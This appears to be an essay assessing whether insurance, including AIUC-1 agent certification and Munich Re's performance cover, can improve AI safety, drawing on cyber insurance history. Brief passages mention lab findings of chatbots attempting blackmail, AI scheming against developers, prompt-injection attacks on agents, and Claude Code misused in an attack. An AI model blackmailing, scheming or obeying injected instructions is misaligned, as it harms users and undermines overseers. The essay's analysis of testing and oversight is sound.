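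That range is too wide to set a price, but it is much less of a problem for setting a discount. If a competitor's chatbot has just as many users and gives dangerous advice half as often, its expected claims are about half as large, whatever the other two rates are, provided they are similar for both companies. An insurer may therefore be able to rank two developers fairly well while having little idea what either should pay. The ranking depends on the quality of the tests, which have to resemble real use.

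Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes pricing of this sort. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he lists what an insurer can observe before any loss: the computing power used to train a model, evaluations of its capabilities and safety, and how widely the developer deploys it. Computing power and deployment are better evidence of how much harm a developer could do than of how careful it is. To judge how careful it is, the insurer depends mostly on the safety evaluations.

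*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It converts three things into the loss figures that an insurance contract needs: the agent's observed behaviour, the setting in which a company deploys it and what the customer stands to lose. It notes that earlier legal and policy work left this conversion outside the contract.

A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, reported by CSIS, found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all and must therefore "price uncertainty rather than risk". Developers restrict access to some of these models, and the leading ones score so highly on public benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish them.

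### Cover for a missed performance target

The German reinsurer Munich Re already uses tests to price one kind of AI insurance. It has insured the performance of machine learning models since 2018. Its white paper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model falls short, Munich Re pays for the resulting losses. Before selling the cover, Munich Re's specialists examine the model to estimate how likely it is to miss the target and by how much, and base the premium on that estimate.

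Jascha Prosiegel, who led Munich Re's underwriting of AI risks in North America, described an AI model to actuaries in 2023 as a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate. The insurer covers the errors above the expected number. It can therefore price the risk using the vendor's test data, where it would use past claims for other kinds of insurance.

Suppose the fraud model missed 80 of 10,000 known frauds in a test, a miss rate of 0.8%. The vendor expects another 10,000 frauds next year, and the insurer pays if the model misses more than 100. If the true miss rate is 0.8%, the chance of a payout is about 1%. But the true rate may differ from the test result, and allowing for this raises the chance to about 6%. If the test had been ten times as large and found the same miss rate, the chance would be under 2%. The vendor would then get a lower premium for the same model because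 it had supplied better evidence.

This assumes that next year's frauds will resemble the ones in the test. They may not, because criminals change their methods and customers change how they pay. Actuaries call this drift. Prosiegel's team looked at how a model's performance had varied over time and across subsets of the data, and at stress tests.

The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports that Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, has partnered with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover. Mosaic's examples include a valuation tool that must come within 10% of the sale price and an inspection system that must find 95% of defects. Mosaic wants historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes before it offers cover.

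These products suit risks where a model makes many predictions and the customer soon learns whether each one was right. The contract also defines what counts as failure, so nobody needs a court to decide whether the model was defective. Munich Re says this kind of AI insurance suits frequent, small losses.

Generative AI is harder to insure. Munich Re says it can cover false or harmful output if the evaluation is limited to one specified task, the developer restricts what users can enter, both sides define failure clearly, and the tests represent the full range of inputs. If the product runs on another company's model, Munich Re may pause the cover or change the threshold or fee when that model changes.

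A general-purpose chatbot meets almost none of these conditions. People ask it about anything, nobody may notice a wrong answer for months, and a court decides what an injury is worth. Munich Re suggests a way to estimate some harms without a fixed target. For privacy breaches, it would simulate many attacks on a model and use the success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. But the insurer also needs to know how many attacks to expect. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, then 20,000 attempts a year lead to two breaches, and 2 million lead to 200. Attackers decide how often to try, and they learn from their failures. Munich Re hopes to move from performance cover to full liability cover as courts settle the law.

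*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise in different perils. Munich Re concentrates on performance and drift, while others concentrate on hallucinations, intellectual property or deepfakes. The comparison relied on public descriptions because insurers rarely publish their policy wording.

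### Charging for ambiguity

One objection to all of these methods is that developers replace models before insurers have learned how often those models fail. Drift is a manageable version of this problem, since the world changes but the model does not. A new model, however, can do things that nobody tested the old one for.

Weil replies that liability policies usually last only a year. The insurer would cover the developer's whole operation and reassess it after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights publicly. Employers' insurance for workplace injuries already adjusts to changes during the year. The insurer bases the premium on estimated payroll and corrects it once it knows the actual figure.

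Weil expects insurers to charge extra where the risk remains unclear, and he calls this a "tax on opacity and misalignment". Developers could lower it by making their systems easier to evaluate. This can work, as in the fraud example, where the vendor with the larger test paid less. But the larger test did not make the model any better, and a safer model with poor documentation could cost more to insure than a riskier one with good documentation. I still expect some gain in safety, because developers can fix the weaknesses they find. However, insurers have to be more lenient about a fault that a developer reports than about one it might be hiding, or developers will learn not to look for faults.

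Competition could also erode the surcharge. When several insurers estimate the same unclear risk, the one with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price and tends to win the customer, whether or not the estimate is right. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss data. These cases show that insurers will price new risks, but the prices may not reflect how careful the customer is, and in cyber insurance they often did not.

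Weil concedes that extreme catastrophes would hardly affect the premium, because the insurer could not pay for them. He argues that the same precautions, such as security against model theft and close monitoring of agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses. That is plausible, but an insurer would discount the premium only for the ordinary claims that a precaution prevents, so the discount would give a developer no reason to buy protection that matters only in a catastrophe.

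### What prices reflect today

Insurers can charge less for good systems than for bad ones when a model does one measurable job, as in Munich Re's performance cover. Even there, the public evidence covers only the pricing method. Munich Re's white paper gives no premium rates, and neither it nor The Royal Gazette's account of the Mosaic product reports how much a particular safety measure saves a customer. Weil only predicts that transparent developers would pay lower premiums.

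An insurer could already charge most deployers by size, sector and amount of AI use, and compare test results for similar products, if it asked for that information. For frontier developers, however, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers lack sophisticated risk models and cannot reward good behaviour effectively without them. Dattani and Kvist have an interest in pointing out this gap because they co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and is building such models, but Gallagher Re's analysis supports their claim.

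Most AI risk falls under policies that are not priced for it. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. CSIS also cites the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent cover. Under those policies, a company that tests its agents thoroughly pays the same for its AI risk as one that does not test them.

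## Safety standards and testing as conditions of cover

An insurer can refuse to cover companies that lack a safeguard even if it doesn't know how much the safeguard reduces claims. It would need that estimate to set a discount that matches the fall in expected claims, but to refuse cover it only has to judge that the safeguard is worth having. For example, it could refuse to cover any AI customer-service agent that issues refunds without a spending cap, without knowing whether a cap prevents one loss in ten or nine in ten. The refusal changes a company's conduct only if the company needs the policy, and AI vendors often want one because it helps them win customers.

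### From a customer's contract to a vendor's safeguards

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can act on their accounts. The bank asks the vendor who will pay if the agent leaks account data. The vendor is a startup whose own promise to pay is worth little, so it looks for insurance. An insurer offers a policy on condition that the vendor passes certain tests and fixes the faults they reveal. If the vendor refuses, it loses the bank's contract, which may be worth far more than the tests cost. When the policy expires a year later, the insurer can demand new tests, add requirements or decline to renew.

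Trout and colleagues describe this chain and give copyright as an early example. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and competitors such as OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months. Smaller vendors bought insurance to make their promises credible. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, who has invested in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gives a similar example in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with AIUC's Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. The founder of Tasklet, an agent product, had seen no serious misbehaviour from his agents but wanted insurance to show to large customers.

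Dattani adds that large buyers ask vendors for a certification report. A bank can demand a report, and a vendor can improve its agent to get one, without anybody buying insurance. Insurers add something only if they pay for better tests, learn from claims, or refuse to cover vendors that the bank would have accepted.

It is hard to tell how many buyers make such demands. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) reports that they increasingly do, but Schellman sells the audits. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, tells vendors in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the clearest reason to get certified would be demand from buyers. He also discusses what vendors might gain without that demand, so he evidently does not assume that every vendor faces it.

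### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some controls are technical, such as a filter that checks an agent's answers against source documents to catch invented ones. Others are legal or organisational, such as a plan for responding when the agent fails.

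Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the vendor to fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with test cases. Some try to make it invent facts or leak data, while others use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads.
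4. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC bases its tests on a database of incidents. Air Canada's misleading chatbot, for example, is one reason it tests for invented answers that cost money. The database also includes laboratory findings, such as chatbots attempting blackmail. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) put an internal agent called aIQ Capture through more than 900 tests.

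The vendor pays for certification, and Kvist broadly confirmed that the price ranges from five to six figures. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. If an agent fails before certification, the vendor can fix it and try again. Failing a later quarterly test puts the certificate at risk, but AIUC has published neither a deadline for repairs nor a grace period, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. This is a serious omission for a condition of cover, because a bank that relies on the certificate needs to know when it would lapse.

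KPMG's announcement names several other certificate holders: the customer-service agent company Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the software-building tools Cursor and Lovable. Most of these companies sell AI products to businesses, which is consistent with demand coming from corporate purchasing departments. Individual users, such as the pastor who sued over ChatGPT's medical advice, have no purchasing department to ask for a certificate on their behalf.

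### Cover for certified agents, and what competitors check

Vendors can buy insurance after certification, but do not have to. AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs was the first to take out a policy backed by AIUC-1. Its announcement gives the example of an agent that provides a customer with incorrect information, but does not mention a limit, premium or exclusions.

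Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay the claims, and AIUC earns more if the policies are profitable. Mindgard relays reports that Beazley, an established insurer, is one of the insurers backing the policies.

*The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) describes a similar approach at Armilla, the AI insurance company that published it. Armilla uses third-party evaluations and certificates to set its terms and prices. It also considers whether a customer follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. A certificate under that standard shows that the organisation has a system for managing AI risks, but not that a particular agent resists attack.

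Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. Questions cost less than tests, and they can make a company notice that nobody is responsible for its AI. But a company that answers "yes" to a question about testing may have tested its agent only once, badly, a year ago. Since that answer is true, the insurer can't cancel the policy on the grounds that the company lied. Cyber insurers have relied heavily on security questionnaires, so their record is the best guide to how well such questions work.

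CFC, another insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. This clarifies which losses CFC covers, but naming AI in a policy does not require the customer to do anything. Testudo, a startup that CSIS lists among the early AI specialists, compiles data on lawsuits and found that cumulative US cases involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Such data can help an insurer estimate how often companies get sued, but not determine which safeguards prevent lawsuits.

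CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI products at $25–50 million per customer. Cover of that size could matter a great deal to a startup, but it is small compared with claims that already run into billions.

### Standards that fire and car insurers built

AIUC's founders base much of their optimism on history. Their oldest example is the Philadelphia fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped start in 1752. It set rules, such as how far apart houses should stand, and sent inspectors to check. Insurers later helped create three institutions whose standards reached far beyond the insurers' customers.

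Underwriters Laboratories began in the 1890s, when electricity was causing new kinds of fire. Fire insurers funded it to study the hazards, write standards and certify products. Kvist attributes its success to insurers' data on what went wrong and their direct interest in fixing it. The kind of product it tested also helped, because a lamp that overheats in a laboratory will probably overheat in a house, and the manufacturer can keep making the same lamp for years. Manufacturers later paid for the certificates, as AI vendors do now, so a standard can still work when the company being tested pays.

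The National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896, writes model safety codes that have no legal force until state or local governments adopt them. According to CSIS, governments almost always do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly. Once a code becomes law, builders must comply even if they never think about insurance, whereas AIUC-1 is voluntary and vendors can ignore it if their customers don't ask for it.

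The **Insurance Institute for Highway Safety**, founded in 1959, is credible because car insurers pay for its crash tests and it publishes the results, so a manufacturer cannot choose a more lenient tester or hide a bad result. In Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Kvist also uses the example of crash tests, noting that independent bodies run them, not Toyota. By contrast, an AI vendor volunteers for AIUC-1, pays for it and chooses which agent to submit. ElevenLabs and KPMG announced how many tests their agents underwent, but not how many they passed.

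Trout and colleagues credit the Institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile during the 20th century. The Institute was founded more than halfway through that century, so the figure is weak evidence of how much its work achieved.

### Who has a reason to be strict

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps vendors fix their agents before it tests them. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The accounting profession has seen a similar problem with SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's security controls. According to a headline in the Journal of Accountancy, promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports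 threaten the reports' credibility.

Schellman says it only assesses companies and does not advise them. This protects the independence of the document audit, but AIUC runs the technical tests and has also helped the vendor prepare for them.

AIUC's founders have a better answer, which is that rating agencies lost no money directly when their ratings were wrong, while AIUC earns less if certified agents cause losses. Whether this makes AIUC strict depends on the amounts. Suppose it earns $50,000 for certifying a vendor, and expects $1 million a year in profit-linked pay from all its policies together. A vendor with weak safeguards has a 10% chance of a claim large enough to wipe out that $1 million. Certifying and insuring this vendor earns AIUC $50,000 and costs it $100,000 on average, so it does better to refuse. But if the same vendor wants only the certificate, AIUC collects the $50,000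 and has no pay at risk. (These figures are invented.)

The financial incentive is therefore strongest where certified companies also buy the insurance. Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. This threat may be the stronger check on AIUC, but it depends on insurers noticing that the standard is weak before competitors adopt one just as lenient.

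In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership gives the standard the support of an established professional body, but AIUC still has a financial interest in the result.

### Whether the tests measure what causes harm

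Testing a running agent gives much better evidence than reading its owner's policies. Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of testing, and that repairs often cut these failure rates by 90%. A vendor that achieves such a reduction has probably fixed real faults, but the benefit of the repairs depends on how the agent fails in use.

If customers stumble on a fault, cutting the rate from 25% to 2.5% prevents nine failures in ten. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time before the repairs and 22% afterwards. A hundred attempts after the repairs would succeed at least once 92% of the time. The podcast's host cited research in which human testers got past every defence they faced, and asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing. Kvist replied that it is a judgement call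 that depends on how much assurance buyers will pay for.

A large number of passed tests can also make an agent look more reliable than the results show. If an agent passed all of 900 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 300, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 requests a year would fail more than 300 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but AIUC designs many of them to be unusually hostile. Passing them may be strong evidence that an agent resists data theft but weak evidence that it gives sound medical advice to a customer who describes the symptoms badly.

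CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them. A company short of time will tend to write the document, because it takes less time than building a safeguard and earns the same certificate.

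This weakness affects rare disasters that hurt third parties, which are the harms where insurance is most promising in theory. A bank has little reason to care whether a coding agent could help a criminal attack a hospital. Kvist says this is why the society controls were probably the most controversial part of the standard. To its credit, AIUC included them anyway, arguing that one bad incident could discourage adoption across the industry. But it cannot rely on customers to make those controls stricter.

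A certificate also does not necessarily cover the agent a customer uses. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which model, tools and data flows the audit includes. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer completed the process for its own agent in four weeks. The remaining work matters because a customer who connects a certified voice agent to a payment system gives it a new way to cause losses.

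### Keeping up with new models

Quarterly tests are frequent by auditing standards, but a vendor can replace the model behind its agent the day after a test, and the new model may then run for almost three months before AIUC tests it. Munich Re's performance cover deals with this more directly by letting the insurer pause the cover or change its terms when the underlying model changes. A certificate could also address it by requiring a new test after every major change of model, tools or permissions. Small changes would still be a problem, because vendors make them constantly and cannot pay for a full round of tests each time.

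AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. A later update added controls for the Model Context Protocol, a common but risky way of connecting agents to other software. AIUC can respond much faster than a legislature, but Mindgard notes that these controls arrived when the protocol was already widespread.

### Whether certified companies have fewer losses

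Kvist's figures show that vendors fail fewer tests in later rounds of the same process, but not that their losses fall. Some of that improvement may come from learning what AIUC tests for. ElevenLabs and KPMG do not compare losses before and after certification, so their announcements are evidence that companies will submit to testing, but not that the testing protects anyone.

Settling the question with claims data will take a long time. In the previous section's example, the insurer needed about 2,300 company-years of data from companies with the safeguard. With 100 certified companies, that would take about 23 years. The comparison would also overstate the benefit of certification if careful companies were the first to seek it.

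Insurers could learn sooner from smaller failures. A customer-service agent may handle thousands of conversations a day, and its owner can count unauthorised refunds, wrong answers and leaked records long before anyone sues. AIUC could ask vendors for these counts before and after certification to check whether agents that do well in its tests also do well with real customers. If agents do well in the tests but not with customers, insurers are requiring the wrong safeguards.

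## What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurers have spent more than twenty years trying to learn which safeguards prevent losses, and CSIS finds that the first specialist AI insurers are following their example closely. The cyber insurance market grew after 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to report stolen personal data. People who learned of a breach could sue, so companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits.

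Many people expected cyber insurance to make computers safer. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* (2006) predicted that insurers would charge companies with better security less, so companies would adopt good practices to save money. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss what was holding the market back. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the hope behind that meeting was that insurers would learn from claims which controls worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, while a regulator might take many years to pass one rule.

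Daniel Schwarcz is one of the law professors who had already criticised the thesis of regulation by insurance, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy. They conclude that cyber insurance did not improve security as hoped, because insurers helped companies cover the costs of attacks and avoid liability but did little to prevent them.

### Why insurers learned so little

Insurers lacked data because companies hid attacks. The law made companies report stolen personal data, but usually not ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. Companies may not report every data breach even when the law requires it. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a survey of security leaders in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report one.

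The data insurers did have went out of date, because attackers changed their methods when companies improved their defences. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware claims surprised insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

Insurers also relied on what customers told them. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examined 24 application forms from British and American insurers, which applicants typically filled in themselves. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and still have old accounts without it. Insurers could have sent experts to check, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and customers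 wanted light assessments, and insurers feared losing business to less demanding rivals. Hanson and Straub (2026), in *Cyber Insurance, Audit, and Policy*, still say cover is expensive and hard to get because insurers have trouble assessing risk.

Most insurers cannot measure security, so they set prices by revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff object that companies learn from this pricing that better security will not lower their premiums. But size does predict losses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), in which two researchers at the cyber insurer Coalition review 18 studies, cites an analysis by Gallagher Re that found revenue was the best predictor of claims. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another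 3%. An insurer can therefore stay solvent even if its prices do not reward any precautions.

Even an accurate discount may be too small to change what customers do. The same review reports claims data from the insurer At-Bay. Claims frequency was 0.19% for customers who ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers and 0.07% for those who used Google's cloud service. Suppose these are yearly rates, the whole difference comes from the choice of email system, and a claim costs the insurer $300,000 (an invented figure). Switching would then save the insurer an average of $360 a year per customer, and few companies would move their email for a discount of that size. Refusing to insure companies that run their own email servers would put far more pressure on them to switch.

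### The reports that nobody writes

After an attack, a company hires investigators to find out how the attackers got in. Their report could show an insurer which safeguards failed, but it could also help people who sue the company. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators, because American courts protect many communications that lawyers need to give legal advice from disclosure.

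*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Many said they could no longer rely on courts to keep such reports secret after a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a written report before that ruling and at most 25% did afterwards.

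Insurers almost never received written findings. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them take photographs. Without these findings, insurers often cannot tell which safeguards a customer had when it was attacked.

Insurers are partly responsible for lawyers avoiding written reports, because they recommend law firms to their customers. Lawyers who got much of their work this way were especially likely to avoid such reports. Secrecy can save an insurer money on the current claim, while better data would benefit the insurer only over years, and only if it collected the data from many customers.

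Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and the lawyers and insurers agreed that the insurers received little.

### Paying ransoms

Cyber policies may also cover ransoms. Suppose criminals demand $1 million, and restoring the files without their help would cost $3 million in lost business. An insurer that covers both saves $2 million by paying. But the money rewards the criminals and helps them attack others, most of whom are probably other insurers' customers or have no insurance. (These figures are invented.)

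Better preparation makes companies less likely to pay ransoms, but many still pay. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a study in which companies that could recover their data paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for companies that could not. Criminals may also threaten to publish stolen data, and backups don't protect against that.

Insurers argue that their advice and emergency services make ransomware attacks rarer and less damaging. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, Kyle Logue and Adam Shniderman rejected this argument in a 2021 article. Logue also developed the optimistic theory of insurance with Ben-Shahar.

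### Stricter terms after the ransomware losses

The ransomware losses also made insurers more demanding. Trout reports that they reached a consensus on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Pain and Romanosky give two examples from the insurer Allianz, which refused to cover a financial company with inadequate protection for its computers and network, and an airport that, among other weaknesses, did not require multi-factor authentication for remote access.

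Surveys suggest that many companies responded, but the numbers vary widely:

- Delinea found that about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them.
- Sophos found that 76% had invested more in security in order to apply for insurance.
- Netwrix surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security professionals. According to IT Security Guru's *Half of organisations with cyber insurance implemented additional security measures to qualify* (2023), 28% of organisations made changes to reduce their premium and 22% had to improve their security to be eligible at all.

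All three companies sell security products, so they benefit when people believe that insurers require those products. A customer that bought a product before applying for insurance may also have done so for reasons unrelated to the insurer. Netwrix's figures are more useful because they separate companies that had to improve their security from those that wanted a lower premium.

Ransomware attacks would have led companies to strengthen their defences to some extent even if insurers had demanded nothing. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, compared companies that had suffered publicly disclosed ransomware attacks with similar companies that had not. The two groups had used a similar range of security tools before the attacks, but the victims widened theirs more afterwards.

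It is also unclear how far prices now depend on security. In an article by the broker Assured (2025), a researcher at the insurer Coalition says its underwriters review all of a customer's controls and adjust the premium accordingly. This contradicts Schwarcz and Wolff's account, at least for one insurer. But in a 2026 report from the insurers' own association, Pain and Romanosky found that insurers still struggle to tell safe customers from risky ones. They add that a company will not spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit.

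### Whether the required controls reduce losses

Multi-factor authentication protects individual accounts very well. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites a Microsoft study in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by 99%. In a study of Google accounts, checks tied to a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away their passwords, and 76% of targeted attacks. Microsoft and Google were both evaluating their own products.

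The results for whole companies are much weaker. The broker Marsh compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims and scored eleven controls. A higher score meant a stronger association with fewer claims:

| Control | Score |
|---|---|
| Hardening (locking down the settings of computers and servers) | 5.58 |
| Restricting accounts with special privileges | 2.92 |
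| Monitoring individual computers | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication ranked last of the eleven controls, although it is one that insurers agree on. This may be because an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Marsh's clients may also face more skilled attackers than ordinary account holders do. The comparison examined each control separately, so it could not rule out that companies with one good control also had several others. Insurance Portal's *cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* describes a later analysis in which Marsh's experts stressed that companies have to deploy controls fully and configure them properly.

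The review found that the most effective measures were reducing the number of ways into a network and installing security updates quickly. Both require ongoing work, which a yearly questionnaire captures poorly. Some insurers now scan customers' internet-facing systems continuously. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and an insurer that detects a vulnerability can warn the customer before an attacker finds it. In March 2024, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it. Scanning and warning customers in this way is much closer to what the experts of 2012 wanted, but scans from outside cannot show how well a company protects its internal systems.

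Many customers do not use the help that insurers offer. The Geneva Association cites a survey in which 32.5% of respondents did not know of any free risk management services in their policy. Shauhin Talesh, who studied the industry through interviews and observation, concludes that these services make insurers and their customers look responsible but are largely symbolic.

### Whether insured companies became safer

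Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen, comes closer to testing whether insurance itself works than studies of individual security controls do. It used more than a decade of data on Marsh clients with revenues under $1 billion. The study grouped companies whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that did not, allowing for differences in size, industry and location. It found no statistically significant change in the chance of a ransomware attack after companies bought insurance.

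Marsh, which earns money when companies buy insurance, presents this as good news, because some companies feared that insurance would attract criminals. But the study did not detect a fall in attacks either, which counts against the thesis of regulation by insurance, though not conclusively. A modest fall could be too small to detect, and much of the data comes from before insurers became stricter. Insured companies also have more reason to tell their broker about an attack, which could hide a real improvement. The study measured only how often attacks happened, and insurers' emergency services mainly affect how much damage attacks do.

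*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a working paper on large American listed companies, finds that companies with cyber insurance had worse security ratings and suffered more attacks. It concludes that they used insurance as a substitute for better defences. That would be moral hazard, but adverse selection could produce the same pattern, because companies that expect attacks have more reason to buy insurance.

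The paper's account of the retailer Target shows why a large company might not invest more in security. Target lost $252 million in a data breach. Insurance paid $90 million and tax deductions saved $57 million, leaving a loss of $105 million, about 0.1% of its 2014 sales.

Trout points out that cyber insurance is now profitable and that insurers control their loss ratios (the share of premiums they pay out in claims). This is good evidence that insurers can survive in a fast-changing market, but weak evidence about safety, because an insurer that doubles its premiums halves its loss ratio even if its customers suffer just as many attacks.

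CSIS credits underwriters with determining what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice, but also says the market matured without developing a way to verify customers' security. Both claims are plausible, because insurers influenced which controls companies bought but had much less influence over how well companies used them.

### Merck and the meaning of war

Uncertain policy wording weakened insurers' influence further. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused roughly $10 billion in damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered any risk not specifically excluded. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action".

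A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck, and in 2023 an appeals court agreed, holding that the exclusion applied only to military action. The trial judge noted that the insurers had known about cyberattacks by governments but had not changed the wording. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

Insurers that did not think they were covering such an attack had no reason to charge Merck more for weak network security or to demand improvements. The dispute after the attack was about who had launched it and what counts as war, and better security at Merck would not have changed either.

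Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks. The exclusion protects insurers from enormous losses, but it gives them less reason to help customers defend against these attacks. Insurers and customers may also dispute whether it applies, because it is often hard to prove who was behind an attack.

AI losses raise the same problem. Leung and colleagues found that cyber, crime, employment and media policies, among others, may cover AI losses without mentioning them. An underwriter who does not realise that a crime policy might cover fraud by an AI agent will not ask how the customer supervises its agents.

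### AI-driven attacks and cyber underwriting in 2026

AI has made cyber insurers' old problems harder. Pain and Romanosky describe how generative AI helps criminals, including those with little technical skill, to write malware, personalise phishing messages and search for weaknesses. They cite a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to carry out most of an attack without human help.

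Past claims predict future losses less well when attackers can change their methods this quickly, and a questionnaire completed in January may be of little use by June. Pain and Romanosky recommend that insurers obtain frequent data on vulnerabilities from technology companies and assess customers continuously. They say insurers are already making progress on many of these proposals, though most insurers still cannot see enough of their customers' internal systems.

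Underwriters also have to consider the customer's own AI. An AI agent with access to a company's files gives attackers another way in, for example through prompt injection. The controls that insurers usually require may not help against other AI-assisted crimes, such as the fraud against Arup, which did not depend on breaking into a network.

Competition may make it harder for insurers to respond with stricter terms. Assured reported in 2025 that American cyber premiums had fallen for the first time, by 2.3% to $7.1 billion. Lower prices explained part of the fall, but some in the industry also pointed to stricter eligibility rules. Still, when insurers compete on price, customers can more easily find one that asks fewer questions.

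### Which failures are likely to recur with AI

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider cyber insurance an encouraging precedent because it started small and became a thriving business. They expect AI insurance to grow in the same way. It may, but the cyber market grew for years without showing that it made its customers safer.

Insurers will lack data on many AI risks. Companies have little reason to publicise their AI agents' mistakes, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that self-driving cars are an exception, because their crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to build reliable models.

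Adaptive attackers matter less for AI insurance than for cyber insurance, since many AI harms are accidents. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, for example, no one is trying to get around the insurer's requirements. Trout therefore expects AI risk to be less adversarial than cyber risk, at least if AI systems do not scheme against their developers. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that AI changes so quickly that even accidents will be hard to predict, except in narrow uses with a long record.

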